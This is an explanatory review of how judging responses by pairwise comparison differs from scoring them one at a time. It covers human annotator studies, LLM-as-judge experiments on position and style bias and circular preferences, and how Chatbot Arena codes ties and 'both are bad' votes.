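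Other researchers have found similar reversals. In the original 1992 demonstration, people judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Bazerman, one of that study's three researchers, found the same reversal with other colleagues in 1994, when they asked business students about job offers. Another study found it with political candidates. Much of this evidence comes from a few researchers who knew one another's work, and from students making imaginary decisions. The effect may also depend on how many options people see. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the reversal.

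### Five hundred pairs of Alpaca responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported the main early test on language models. Alpaca-7B, a small and now long-outdated model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Mechanical Turk workers then judged responses from 500 pairs. Thirteen workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, while thirteen others saw the pairs and chose response 1, response 2 or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined three of their judgements.

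Workers in this experiment differed in what they saw, as Hsee's students did, but they also answered in different ways, and a different way of answering can reverse a preference by itself. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which everyone saw the same microwave ovens side by side. People who had to choose one favoured a cheap Goldstar, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each oven favoured a more expensive Panasonic.

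To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into choices, as Shah and colleagues did, but recorded two equal scores as "equal". The table shows the share of the 500 pairs in each combination.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| **Scores: response 1 higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
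| **Scores: response 2 higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| **Total** | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The formats agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%. The paper's headline that scores and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time comes from the other 59.4%. That figure does not mean that people who compare usually prefer the response that scored lower.

In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. Only 14.2% of pairs were reversals, in which the response with the higher score lost the comparison. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and 34% of those were reversals. If the two formats were unrelated, about half of those pairs would have been reversals.

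The design of the two tasks helps explain why so many of the disagreements involve ties. The tie button in the comparison task read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", so workers had a reason to avoid it. Scorers had no such instruction and couldn't have followed one, because they didn't know which response theirs would be paired with. Scores alone produced a tie in 27.5% of pairs, and comparisons alone in 17.5%.

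Rounding also created some ties. In their published examples, Bansal and colleagues average three workers' scores and round to a whole number. Averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5, a tie, while averages of 5.33 and 5.67 become 5 and 6, a win, though the gap is half as large.

Bansal and colleagues ran the same test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, on about 42,000 pairs. Its scores and comparisons disagreed on 58% of them, but only 8.9% were reversals. The comparison prompt required it to choose a winner, and the researchers recorded "equal" when its choice changed with the order of the responses, which happened in 47.1% of pairs.

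### Noise or a change of criterion

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities in the two formats, much as Hsee's students did. A simpler possibility is that many of the pairs were close and the workers were inconsistent. If so, two rounds of the same task would also have produced many conflicting answers.

Some of their own figures support the more ordinary explanation. They measured how often one worker's comparison matched the combined label from three others, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". The result was 62.7%, and by the same rule, scores and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. Switching formats therefore seems to reduce agreement no more than switching workers does. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because a single worker is less reliable than three combined, so they could hide a real difference between the formats.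 Neither figure is high, since unrelated labels with the totals in the table would reach about 56%.

Inconsistency alone could also produce the reversals. If one response in each pair is truly better, and it wins 78% of the time in each format independently, then both verdicts are right in 61% of pairs and both are wrong in 5%. The remaining 34% are reversals, even though the criterion hasn't changed. An accuracy of 78% isn't unusually low. The non-experts tested by Findeis and colleagues found the more accurate of two long answers 77% of the time when they picked a winner.

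The two responses' scores were also closer when the formats favoured different responses, with an average gap of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 when both formats favoured the same one. Because the scores were rounded, the smallest gap short of a tie was 1 point, so most of the reversed pairs probably differed by only that much. People who compared the pairs also split their votes more evenly when the two formats disagreed.

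One published example fits this account well. The task was to write a question about how often an event happens, based on a sentence about Dayak warriors driving Chinese fighters across the Sarawak border. Both responses were decent. Scorers gave one 6, 7 and 5, and the other 7, 6 and 7. People who compared the two preferred the lower-scoring one by two votes to one. If either person in that majority had voted the other way, the comparison would have agreed with the scores.

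In another example, the disagreement is much harder to explain by the two responses being close in quality. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about PersonX and PersonY peeling something. One response asked who was better at peeling oranges. The other told a rambling story in which the two share the juice, then answered its own question. Neither response had a blank. The short response got scores of 4, 4 and 5. The story got 2, 1 and 2, and the scorers listed the rules it had broken. Yet two of the three people who compared the responses chose the story, one because its question was easy to answer and the other because it "make[s] a riddle out of it".

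The people comparing may have seen that both responses had failed and picked the one they found clearer or more entertaining. The scorers marked each response against the instructions because they had nothing else to compare it with. That is a real change of criterion, but it is one example with three people on each side. The paper's abstract also describes the opposite effect, with scorers favouring denser responses and people who compared favouring accuracy. If the direction varies from pair to pair, the examples are evidence that criteria can shift, but not that either format consistently favours any particular quality.

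Length doesn't explain the disagreement. The responses people preferred in comparisons averaged 49.5 words, the same as the ones they rejected, and scores didn't rise with length either.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a format in which annotators saw both responses but scored each from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different choice from the scores given to each response separately. That suggests that seeing both responses matters more than whether annotators score or choose, which would fit Hsee's findings. But the paper doesn't report how often two groups who both scored the responses separately would disagree, and that rate might be nearly as high.

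The simplest way to settle the question would be to have the same people judge the same pairs twice in each format. If their judgments differed more between formats than between two rounds of the same format, the extra disagreement would be due to the format.

### Two ways to pick the best of 64

The paper's second result is harder to explain by inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it ranked highest. The researchers tested these selections, along with responses chosen at random, against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. People judged some pairs by comparing the two responses and others by scoring each one. A tie counted as half a win.

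When people compared responses, random picks won 33.9% of the time, picks by the model trained on scores won 39.2%, and picks by the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%. The table shows the gains over random picks in percentage points.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compare | Gain when people score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

A developer who tested by comparison would conclude that comparisons make much better training data than scores, while one who tested by scoring would see hardly any difference. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of testing favours the model trained in the same way. But when people score the responses, the model trained on scores leads by only 0.7 points, or about four instructions out of 553, which is too small to support that claim. The human results do suggest that the large advantage of training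 on comparisons disappears when people score.

Random errors in the training labels can't easily explain this, because they would make a reward model worse at picking responses under both tests. Extra ties among the scores can't explain it either, because they should shrink both gains, and the gain from training on scores hardly changed. The model trained on comparisons seems to have learned to pick responses with some quality that people notice, or care about, mainly when they see two responses together.

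The human evidence isn't conclusive, since chance could move a win rate based on 553 instructions by about four points in either direction. But the pattern recurred with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different kind of reward model. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored responses, those picked by the reward model trained on scores won 47.7% of contests, and those picked by the one trained on comparisons won 42.0%. When it compared responses, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%. The reversal also appeared when the researchers converted the scores into choices before training, so that both reward models learned from the same kind of data by the same formula. In another version, they trained Alpaca-7B further on the chosen responses, and the differences shrank to about one point.

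GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the training labels and judged these extra tests, so its quirks could partly explain the pattern. This part of the paper is still better evidence that the two formats reward different things than the 60% figure is.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the human experiment in full on responses from current models. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a better idea of how inconsistent people are when the format stays the same. People who had preferred one of two responses judged the same pair again in a later session and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called that response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

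Among the pairs from Bansal and colleagues in which the comparison had a winner, the winner also scored higher only 40% of the time. The two responses tied on score in another 40%, and the loser scored higher in 21%. The two formats agreed less often than people agree with themselves, mostly because of ties, but the figure for self-agreement comes from different people judging different material. Close pairs, rounding and ordinary inconsistency probably explain most of the original 60% disagreement, and a change of criterion a smaller part.

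Researchers have studied judge models more. In a small test by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4's scores and comparisons still disagreed on 50% of pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls the problem "score-comparison inconsistency" and offers methods to reduce it. That treats every reversal as a fault in the judge, which may be too harsh, because even a steady judge could reverse its order if it weighed qualities as Hsee's students did.

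The results in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also separate ties from reversals. The paper tested whether 12 judge models gave higher scores to the responses that GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of cases, or 92.6% if ties count as correct, so its scores were tied in 42.5% of cases and reversed in 7.4%. A weaker judge, InternLM2.5 20B, gave tied scores in 69.0% of cases and reversed ones in 14.1%, which is nearly half of the cases without a tie. Since the preferences came from GPT-4 and the scores from other models, some of the reversals must be disagreements between models rather than between comparing and scoring.

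The pattern of many ties and fewer reversals has therefore held up, at least for these judges. But when the scores are tied, the comparison may still be unreliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge responses in both formats. The average gap in score was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of responses. Both judges still picked winners when they had to compare, but on many questions with almost no gap in score, those picks were mostly noise and often changed when the judges compared again.

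Closeness doesn't explain everything, though. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judge models compare texts that people had already rated, once in each order. The judges changed their verdicts mainly on close pairs, but every model also did so on some pairs that people had rated far apart. The paper concludes that the models treat some texts as close because they judge quality differently than people do. Similarly, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* found that when judge models assessed how rich in content speech recordings were, their scores for individual recordings correlated only weakly with their comparisons of the same recordings (0.14 for Gemini 3.1).

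*MENLO* (2025) kept the scale the same and changed what the judge saw, as Hsee did. Judge models graded responses in 47 languages on a five-point scale with detailed written criteria. Some saw one response, some saw one response plus three graded examples, and some saw two responses to the same prompt and graded both. The judges were substantially more reliable when they graded two responses together. So a project can keep absolute grades and still get some of the benefit of comparison, although a grade may then depend on which other response the judge saw.

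Grading side by side could also bring in the weaknesses of comparing. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that a judge model's preference for long responses is more likely to show when it compares. Hsee's explanation predicts that a quality like length will gain weight in a comparison, because it is hard to say whether a 600-word legal memo is long without a 300-word one next to it.

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged legal work of known quality both by scoring it against written criteria and by comparing outputs. Their comparisons favoured the better work more often than chance, but about 66% of that advantage was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps a good output as much as shortness hurts it. The annotators may not have been choosing by length, since good legal work often has to be longer to deal with unusual cases. Comparing good and mediocre memos of equal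 length would help distinguish the two explanations.

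## Experiments with language models as judges

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* has matching comparison and scoring prompts for judging how well responses follow formatting instructions. Judge models reply "A", "B" or "C" (a tie) when they compare, and give a number from 1 to 7 when they score.

The researchers then used the probability the model gave each possible reply, instead of only the reply. If a judge has a 60% chance of answering "6" and a 40% chance of answering "7", its weighted score is 6.4.

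### Why the judge sees each pair twice

Judge models often favour a response because of its position. Averaging the judgments from both orders cancels a constant preference for one position and leaves the preference that depends on the responses themselves. Suppose a judge comparing the bare and explained answers about boiling water gives the explained answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average is 75%, so the explained answer wins. A judge influenced only by position might give 80% and 20%, which average to 50%, or no preference.

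In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) measured this effect in recent judge models. Some were general language models, and others were "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text. The table shows results on JudgeBench, where one response in each of 350 pairs is correct. The last two columns are estimates based on accuracy in a single order, since a judge that changes its verdict must be right in exactly one of the two orders.

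| Judge model | Verdict changes with the order | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B (small decision model) | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29% | 55% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 1% | 93% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 3% | 93% | 4% |

The order of the two responses still strongly affects the verdicts of small, cheap judges, but it hardly affects those of the strongest judges when they reason before answering. When Subramanian sent five decision models the same request twice, they changed at most 4% of their verdicts. Swapping the order changed 8% to 13%, so random variation between calls probably isn't the main cause of those changes.

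Averaging both orders raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 63.3% to 66.6%, but Haiku's only from 69.9% to 70.1%. Swapping the order shows which verdicts are unstable, but it can't add information that the judge lacks. It also misses the pairs in the last column, where the judge gives the same wrong verdict in both orders.

### Agreement between judges and correct verdicts

A judgement is *reliable* if repeating it, or asking another judge, gives the same result. It is *valid* if it measures what the developer asked about. Two studies of comparing versus scoring can therefore seem to contradict each other when one measures reliability and the other measures validity.

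Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case that comparison is reliable, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They wanted language models to adapt their approach to the person asking for advice, for example by comforting someone in a crisis and challenging someone in denial. For each situation, they had a reply someone had written online, and they needed to know which of a model's replies took the most similar approach.

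This was measured in two ways. In the first, a judge model scored each reply separately on two scales, one from −1 (challenging) to +1 (soothing) and the other from −2 to +2 for how well the reply respected reality and the person's own choices. The measure was the distance between these scores and the human reply's scores. In the second, the judge was given a model's reply alongside the human one, in both orders, and compared them on the same qualities.

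Two judge models, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen3.5-27B, judged six replies to each of 300 situations, both by comparing two replies at a time and by scoring each reply separately. The correlation between the judges' preferences was 0.71 with comparisons and 0.36 with scores. They agreed on which of two replies was closer to the human one 88% of the time with comparisons and 75% with scores. Kumar and colleagues estimate that reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about seven calls per reply with scoring and 1.6 with comparisons.

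The difference was even larger for training pairs, each with one reply clearly closer to the human's approach than the other. When one judge built the pairs by comparing replies, the other judge agreed on which reply was closer in 87% or 90% of them, depending on which judge built them. When a judge built the pairs from scores, the other agreed on 53% or 47%, about the rate expected by chance.

Differences in how the judges score the human reply may explain much of this gap. Suppose one judge gives it −1 for comfort and the other gives it 0. A blunt reply is then closest to the human reply for the first judge, and a neutral reply is closest for the second, even if they agree about the blunt and neutral replies. Direct comparison avoids this problem because nobody has to place the human reply on a scale. The judges did disagree about human replies in another part of the study, where Gemma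 classified 16% of them as harsh and unconstructive and Qwen classified 32% that way.

These correlations are for judgments of approach, so they don't show that comparing is twice as reliable for judging quality. Separate quality scores were already more consistent. The judges' scores correlated at 0.59 for replies from one model and 0.78 for replies from different models.

The study also has some evidence of validity. People with experience of giving advice had ranked six replies to each of several situations by what the person asking would want now and by what would help in the longer term. The judges' comparisons matched the majority's order in 73% of pairs, while their separate scores matched it in 63% to 69%, and guessing would match it in 50%. Comparing therefore had an advantage here too, but a much smaller one.

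Kumar and colleagues warn that the two judges may share errors and that popular online advice isn't necessarily good. They also consider the judges more useful for comparing kinds of model than for fine distinctions. One of their results shows that the judges can agree with each other but not with people. After they trained a model partly on Gemma's quality ratings, the two judges rated its advice as less harmful than before, by an average of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, but people rated it as 0.21 points more harmful.

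### Responses that differ only in style

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* tests validity more directly, using responses that should be equally good on the stated criterion. The researchers wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of required words. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all three instructions, then rewrote it to sound more assertive, to use longer and more complex language, or to flatter the user. Both versions followed every instruction, so a judge asked only about the instructions should have declared a tie.

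In a second experiment, the researchers used ordinary questions and responses from MT-Bench, a question set from Zheng and colleagues. They first recorded which response a judge preferred. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the losing response in one of the three styles, with instructions to keep its facts, figures and mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten response, the researchers counted this as a flip.

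| Judge model | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring | Ties when comparing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The flips come from the MT-Bench experiment, and the ties come from the responses that followed every instruction. On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with about 9% of scores.

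The clearer result is that the judges almost always named a winner, even though the prompt offered a tie and defined it. Training a reward model on such verdicts teaches it that one of two equally compliant responses is better, usually for its style. Leaving out the tie option doesn't solve this. In Subramanian's sample from MT-Bench, people had judged 87 of 400 pairs to be ties, but the model judges could answer only A or B, so those pairs had to be dropped when measuring accuracy.

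Style may not have caused all the flips. The average flip rates for the three styles were almost the same, at 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for complex language and 34.9% for flattery, which suggests a common cause, such as o3-mini writing better than some of the older models whose responses it rewrote. Testing a rewrite that kept the original tone would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone. MT-Bench also has no strict answer key for most questions, so a judge could reasonably prefer a clearer or more confident version of the same content.

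These results are consistent with the advice study, since comparison seems to make judge models more sensitive to tone in both cases. Sensitivity to small differences in tone was useful in the advice study because Kumar and colleagues wanted to measure, among other things, whether a reply was challenging or soothing. It produced errors in the formatting experiment, where tone was irrelevant.

### Whether scores are robust or just insensitive

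A judge that gave every response a 6 would tie on every matched pair and never flip. Few flips and many ties are therefore good signs only if the judge also gives different scores to responses that really differ.

Scoring can also hide a bias without removing it. Suppose an assertive tone adds half a point to a response's score. A response that was two points behind still loses, but in a direct comparison the same half point could decide any close pair. Rounding scores to whole numbers hides even more. Two weighted scores would rarely be exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties, which could have erased a small advantage for the assertive version.

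They ran a test that partly answers this objection, pairing a response that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. When the style was left unchanged, the two larger judges could usually identify the better response, whether they compared the two or scored each one, especially when the worse response broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, mainly for responses that broke one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. The scores were therefore sensitive enough to reflect a broken instruction, but the test doesn't show whether they would reflect smaller faults.

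In newer work, Subramanian asked general language models to score 16 responses to the same prompt, of which fewer than half were correct on average. On a coarse scale from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the responses shared the top score, so many wrong responses tied with right ones. When the models used a scale from 1 to 100 and were told to use the whole range, only two to four shared the top score. The table shows how often the top-scoring response was correct, with ties split evenly. A random pick would be correct 47.5% of the time.

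| Judge model | Scale from 1 to 6 | Scale from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 50.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 67.3% | 90.7% |

The judges evidently detected differences between responses that the short scale was too coarse to record. The seven-point scale in the style experiments is almost as short, and repeating those experiments with a 100-point scale would be a good test of whether style has little effect on scores or rounding hides its effect.

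Another of Subramanian's experiments nearly tests both explanations at once, though only for the small judge Kev-4B. It used pairs with a better and a worse answer, and changed one answer in each pair. Some changes affected only style and should have left the verdict the same. One inserted bad reasoning into the better answer and should have moved the verdict against it.

| Change | Correct reaction | Comparing | Scoring |
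|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer sounds angry | Keep the verdict | 40% | 70% |
| Better answer sounds sad | Keep the verdict | 7% | 44% |
| Worse answer is longer | Keep the verdict | 99% | 89% |
| Better answer contains a fallacy | Move against it | 97% | 74% |

Scoring was much less affected by tone, but it also missed more of the fallacies. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least for this judge. Length affected scores slightly more than comparisons, so comparing isn't more vulnerable to every irrelevant feature. An angry tone may make an answer less helpful, in which case some of the changed verdicts are reasonable.

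RM-Bench, a larger set of pairs, shows why a smaller bias doesn't always mean better verdicts. Each pair has a right and a wrong answer, written in plainer or more elaborate styles. The table gives Kev-4B's accuracy.

| Method | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing, both orders | 87.6% | 80.9% | 61.6% |
| Scoring from 1 to 6 | 74.9% | 70.4% | 62.7% |
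| Yes-or-no checklist for each answer | 88.0% | 81.6% | 68.2% |

Scoring cuts the gap between the first and last columns from 26 points to 12, but nearly all of that comes from lower accuracy when the right answer is more elaborate. When the wrong answer is more elaborate, scoring is only about a point more accurate than comparing. The checklist is more useful because it improves accuracy on those pairs without reducing it on the others.

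### Which is better, and is each one good?

Subramanian also asked Kev-4B several kinds of question about the same pairs. The first was which response was better. The second was whether A and B were each correct, high-quality answers, asked separately for each but with both responses in view. The third was the same question with each response shown alone. For the second and third, the response with the higher probability of being good counted as the winner. A checklist covered correctness, completeness and similar points, plus three to six requirements that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for the prompt.

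| Question | JudgeBench (correctness) | LLMBar (following instructions) | MT-Bench (human preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? (both orders) | 66.6% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Is each one good? (seen together) | 65.0% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Is it good? (seen alone) | 69.1% | 78.5% | 73.5% |
| Checklist (seen alone) | 68.3% | 81.1% | 78.3% |

The absolute questions did better at finding the response that followed instructions, while the comparison did better at predicting which response people preferred. Most of these figures could be off by about five points either way, so only the larger differences deserve much attention. The pattern makes sense, though, because a response either follows an instruction or doesn't, whereas the human labels in MT-Bench are themselves comparisons. Attia and Chudziak's warning applies here, because a test based on preferences may favour the format that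 resembles it.

Asking a judge whether each response was good worked about as well when it saw both responses as when it saw one at a time. This is encouraging for asking about preference and acceptability in a single prompt. However, these figures only measure whether the judge gave the better response a higher probability of being good, so a judge could get every pair right and still call two bad responses good.

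The format mattered much less for stronger judges. Of the 14 decision models, four of the weaker ones gained 8 to 17 points in accuracy on LLMBar with the checklist. For the five strongest, the checklist was significantly better than comparing in only one case, on RM-Bench. The best of them, DReX-Max, scored 88.3% on LLMBar when comparing and 87.8% with the checklist. A developer who can afford a better judge may therefore gain more from using one than from changing the question.

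### Circular verdicts

Judge models sometimes prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for these cycles in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using responses from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo, a judge from 2023, produced cycles on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23% of prompts, however far apart the models were.

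Coin flips would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were therefore not much more orderly than guesses, which fits Xu and colleagues' view that it couldn't distinguish the responses. They had already averaged the verdicts over both orders of the responses, and they conclude that position explains a significant part of the problem but that the judges' reasoning is also inconsistent.

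*Pairwise or Pointwise?* found circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the same judges ranked three responses at a time, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the position of the replacement.

Separate scores can't form a circle, where the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, because numbers always have an order. But a judge that can't reliably rank three responses will still give them an order or a tie, which hides the inconsistency. When the judge compares pairs instead, a circle shows the developer that some verdicts are unreliable.

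When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, they found no circles among 20 models, but the ranking still depended on which model they used as the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model slightly raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. Adding a twentieth model to such a ranking takes 19 matches. Xu and colleagues also propose a method that finds opponents of similar strength, much like a binary search, and needs about five matches.

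### Choosing a format for a judge model

Comparison is safer than scoring when the goal is to learn which of two responses people would prefer, or when the important quality is hard to score, such as the approach a piece of advice takes. The judge should see the pair in both orders and be allowed to call a tie, although a low tie rate is weak evidence of how often the responses are actually equal. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer can record it as uncertain or send the pair to a stronger judge.

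Tone can sway even a strong judge's comparisons when it is supposed to be irrelevant. In Subramanian's tests, rewriting the better answer in an angry tone changed most verdicts from every general model, including 91% of those from Opus 5.5 with reasoning. The experiment tested these models only by comparison, so it is unclear how much scoring would have helped.

Judging each response separately is safer when responses must meet a written minimum, or when a response could win by sounding confident. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, making the responses of three low-ranked models more assertive moved those models up considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, but less in one based on scores. For checking a minimum standard, specific yes-or-no questions are probably better than one overall score. Scores that will also be used to rank many responses need a fine scale.

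For questions with a single correct answer, giving the judge a reference answer helps more than either format. With a reference written by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 decision models reached 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, about as accurate as the best reasoning judges. Kev-4B rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, and on RM-Bench it no longer did worse when the wrong answer was more elaborate. But a reference can make the judge less accurate when many answers are acceptable. On prompts with precise instructions, Kev-4B picked the best of four responses 28% of the time with a reference and 50% of the time with the checklist.

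A developer who uses the verdicts to select responses or train a model should check the results with a different judge. Kumar and colleagues used Gemma to pick the best of 64 replies to each situation, then used Qwen to judge the same picks. The improvement in quality measured by Qwen was only 56% of that measured by Gemma, and the improvement in matching the human reply's approach was only 28%. The gap grew with the number of replies Gemma could choose from, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a reply that Gemma overrates.

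## What votes on a public comparison site show

Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, had logged about 1.8 million comparisons by August 2024. Unpaid members of the public write their own prompts and judge the responses. The research organisation LMSYS ran the site at first. It later became a company, LMArena, and the site is now called Arena.

Visitors still compare answers from two anonymous models. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the voting page has a button for preferring each answer, a third marked "tie" and a fourth marked "both are bad". The site added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a 2025 dataset with the same four outcomes. Because "tie" names one button, "draw" here means either a "tie" or a "both are bad" vote.

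The first three buttons record a preference, while the fourth is for answers that aren't good enough. LMArena sets no minimum standard and leaves that judgment to visitors, telling them they may find that both responses "aren't up to your standards". A visitor who slightly prefers A but thinks both answers are poor could press either A or the fourth button, as could the assessors in the study by Sencar and colleagues.

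Judge Arena, a similar site for comparing judge models, left out the fourth button, "both bad". ChuckMcSneed requested it in *Add "both bad" option*, and the site's makers replied that A, B and tie already cover every case, and that "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre". They are right if the only question is which response is better. But another user pointed out that when both models give a 4 or 5 out of 5 to something that deserves a 2, no vote can record the failure.

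### From a vote to a place in the ranking

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site calculates scores with a Bradley–Terry model and counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. A vote for A raises A's score relative to B's. A draw brings the two scores closer together because the site's rule treats it as both a win and a loss, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. On the chess rating scale, a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, so a draw, which is worth only half a win, lowers its score and raises the weaker model's.

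Arena's early ranking code gave "both are bad" the same value as a tie, 0.5. A user quotes the code in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues make the same choice in their own ratings. Arena has since replaced the early code with a program called Arena-Rank, but LMArena didn't say in its announcement how the program codes either label, so the ranking may still treat them the same way.

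Coding the votes differently can change which model leads. Suppose 100 people compare two models, and 40 choose A, 30 choose B, 10 press "tie" and 20 press "both are bad".

| Treatment of draws | A's share of the points | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds count as half a win | 55% | 35 points |
| Neither kind counts | 57% | 50 points |
| "Tie" is half a win for A, "both are bad" is zero | 45% | −35 points |

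The first two results would be the same if 20 people had pressed "tie" and 10 had pressed "both are bad". The third uses the values in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the 2025 dataset in which a zero can mean either a loss or a rejection of both answers. This scoring is reasonable for counting how often a model satisfied someone, but if a ranking program counts A's zero as a win for B, the 20 votes rejecting both answers put B in the lead.

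The user who quoted the early code suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss to a hypothetical perfect AI. This resembles treating the minimum standard as a third competitor, which can give a ranking a zero point. As proposed, though, the perfect AI would never lose, so a Bradley–Terry model couldn't give it a finite strength. The votes would also have to show when an answer met the standard, but a vote for A doesn't guarantee that A did.

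The site also treats the two kinds of draw alike when a conversation continues. After each vote, two new models continue the conversation. If the visitor chose a winner, both models receive the winning answer. After either kind of draw, each receives the previous answer from its own side, so an answer the visitor has just called bad stays in the conversation. About 70% of the votes in the 2025 data were the first in their conversation, so this couldn't have affected them.

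Some of Arena's newer votes record only a choice of A or B, with no draws. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes began to count in May. Visitors can skip the comparison, but Arena discards the skips. These votes help rank models faster, but they can't show how often visitors disliked both answers.

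Arena found that these visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. It therefore added a term for each advantage to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the average effect and remove it from the scores. A visitor normally sees a pair only once, rather than in both orders as a judge model can, so the correction has to be estimated from many votes.

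### Draws and easy questions

Counting a draw as half a win assumes that the two models are about equally good. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on three sets of votes from the site: about 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Draws made up between 30% and 40% of each set.

The researchers ran each rating system through the votes in order. Before each vote, the system used its current ratings to predict a win for A, a win for B or a draw. It predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. After the vote, it updated the ratings. In a second run, it ignored draws when updating. In a third, it skipped updates at random, at the same rate as draws occurred. It still had to predict draws in every run.

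Ignoring draws improved the rating systems' predictions slightly. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo (the standard chess system), 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (another chess system) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (Microsoft's system for matching online players). Skipping random votes instead made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes.

The gains are small in absolute terms. On the search votes, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The experiment also tests only one way of using draws, which is to move the two ratings closer together. The results suggest that this makes predictions slightly worse, but another way of using draws might improve them.

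To find out when draws happen, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts (a *risk ratio* of 1.37). If 35% of votes are usually draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be draws. The risk ratio was 1.35 on the most objective prompts. Highly subjective prompts produced fewer draws, and the levels in between made no clear difference.

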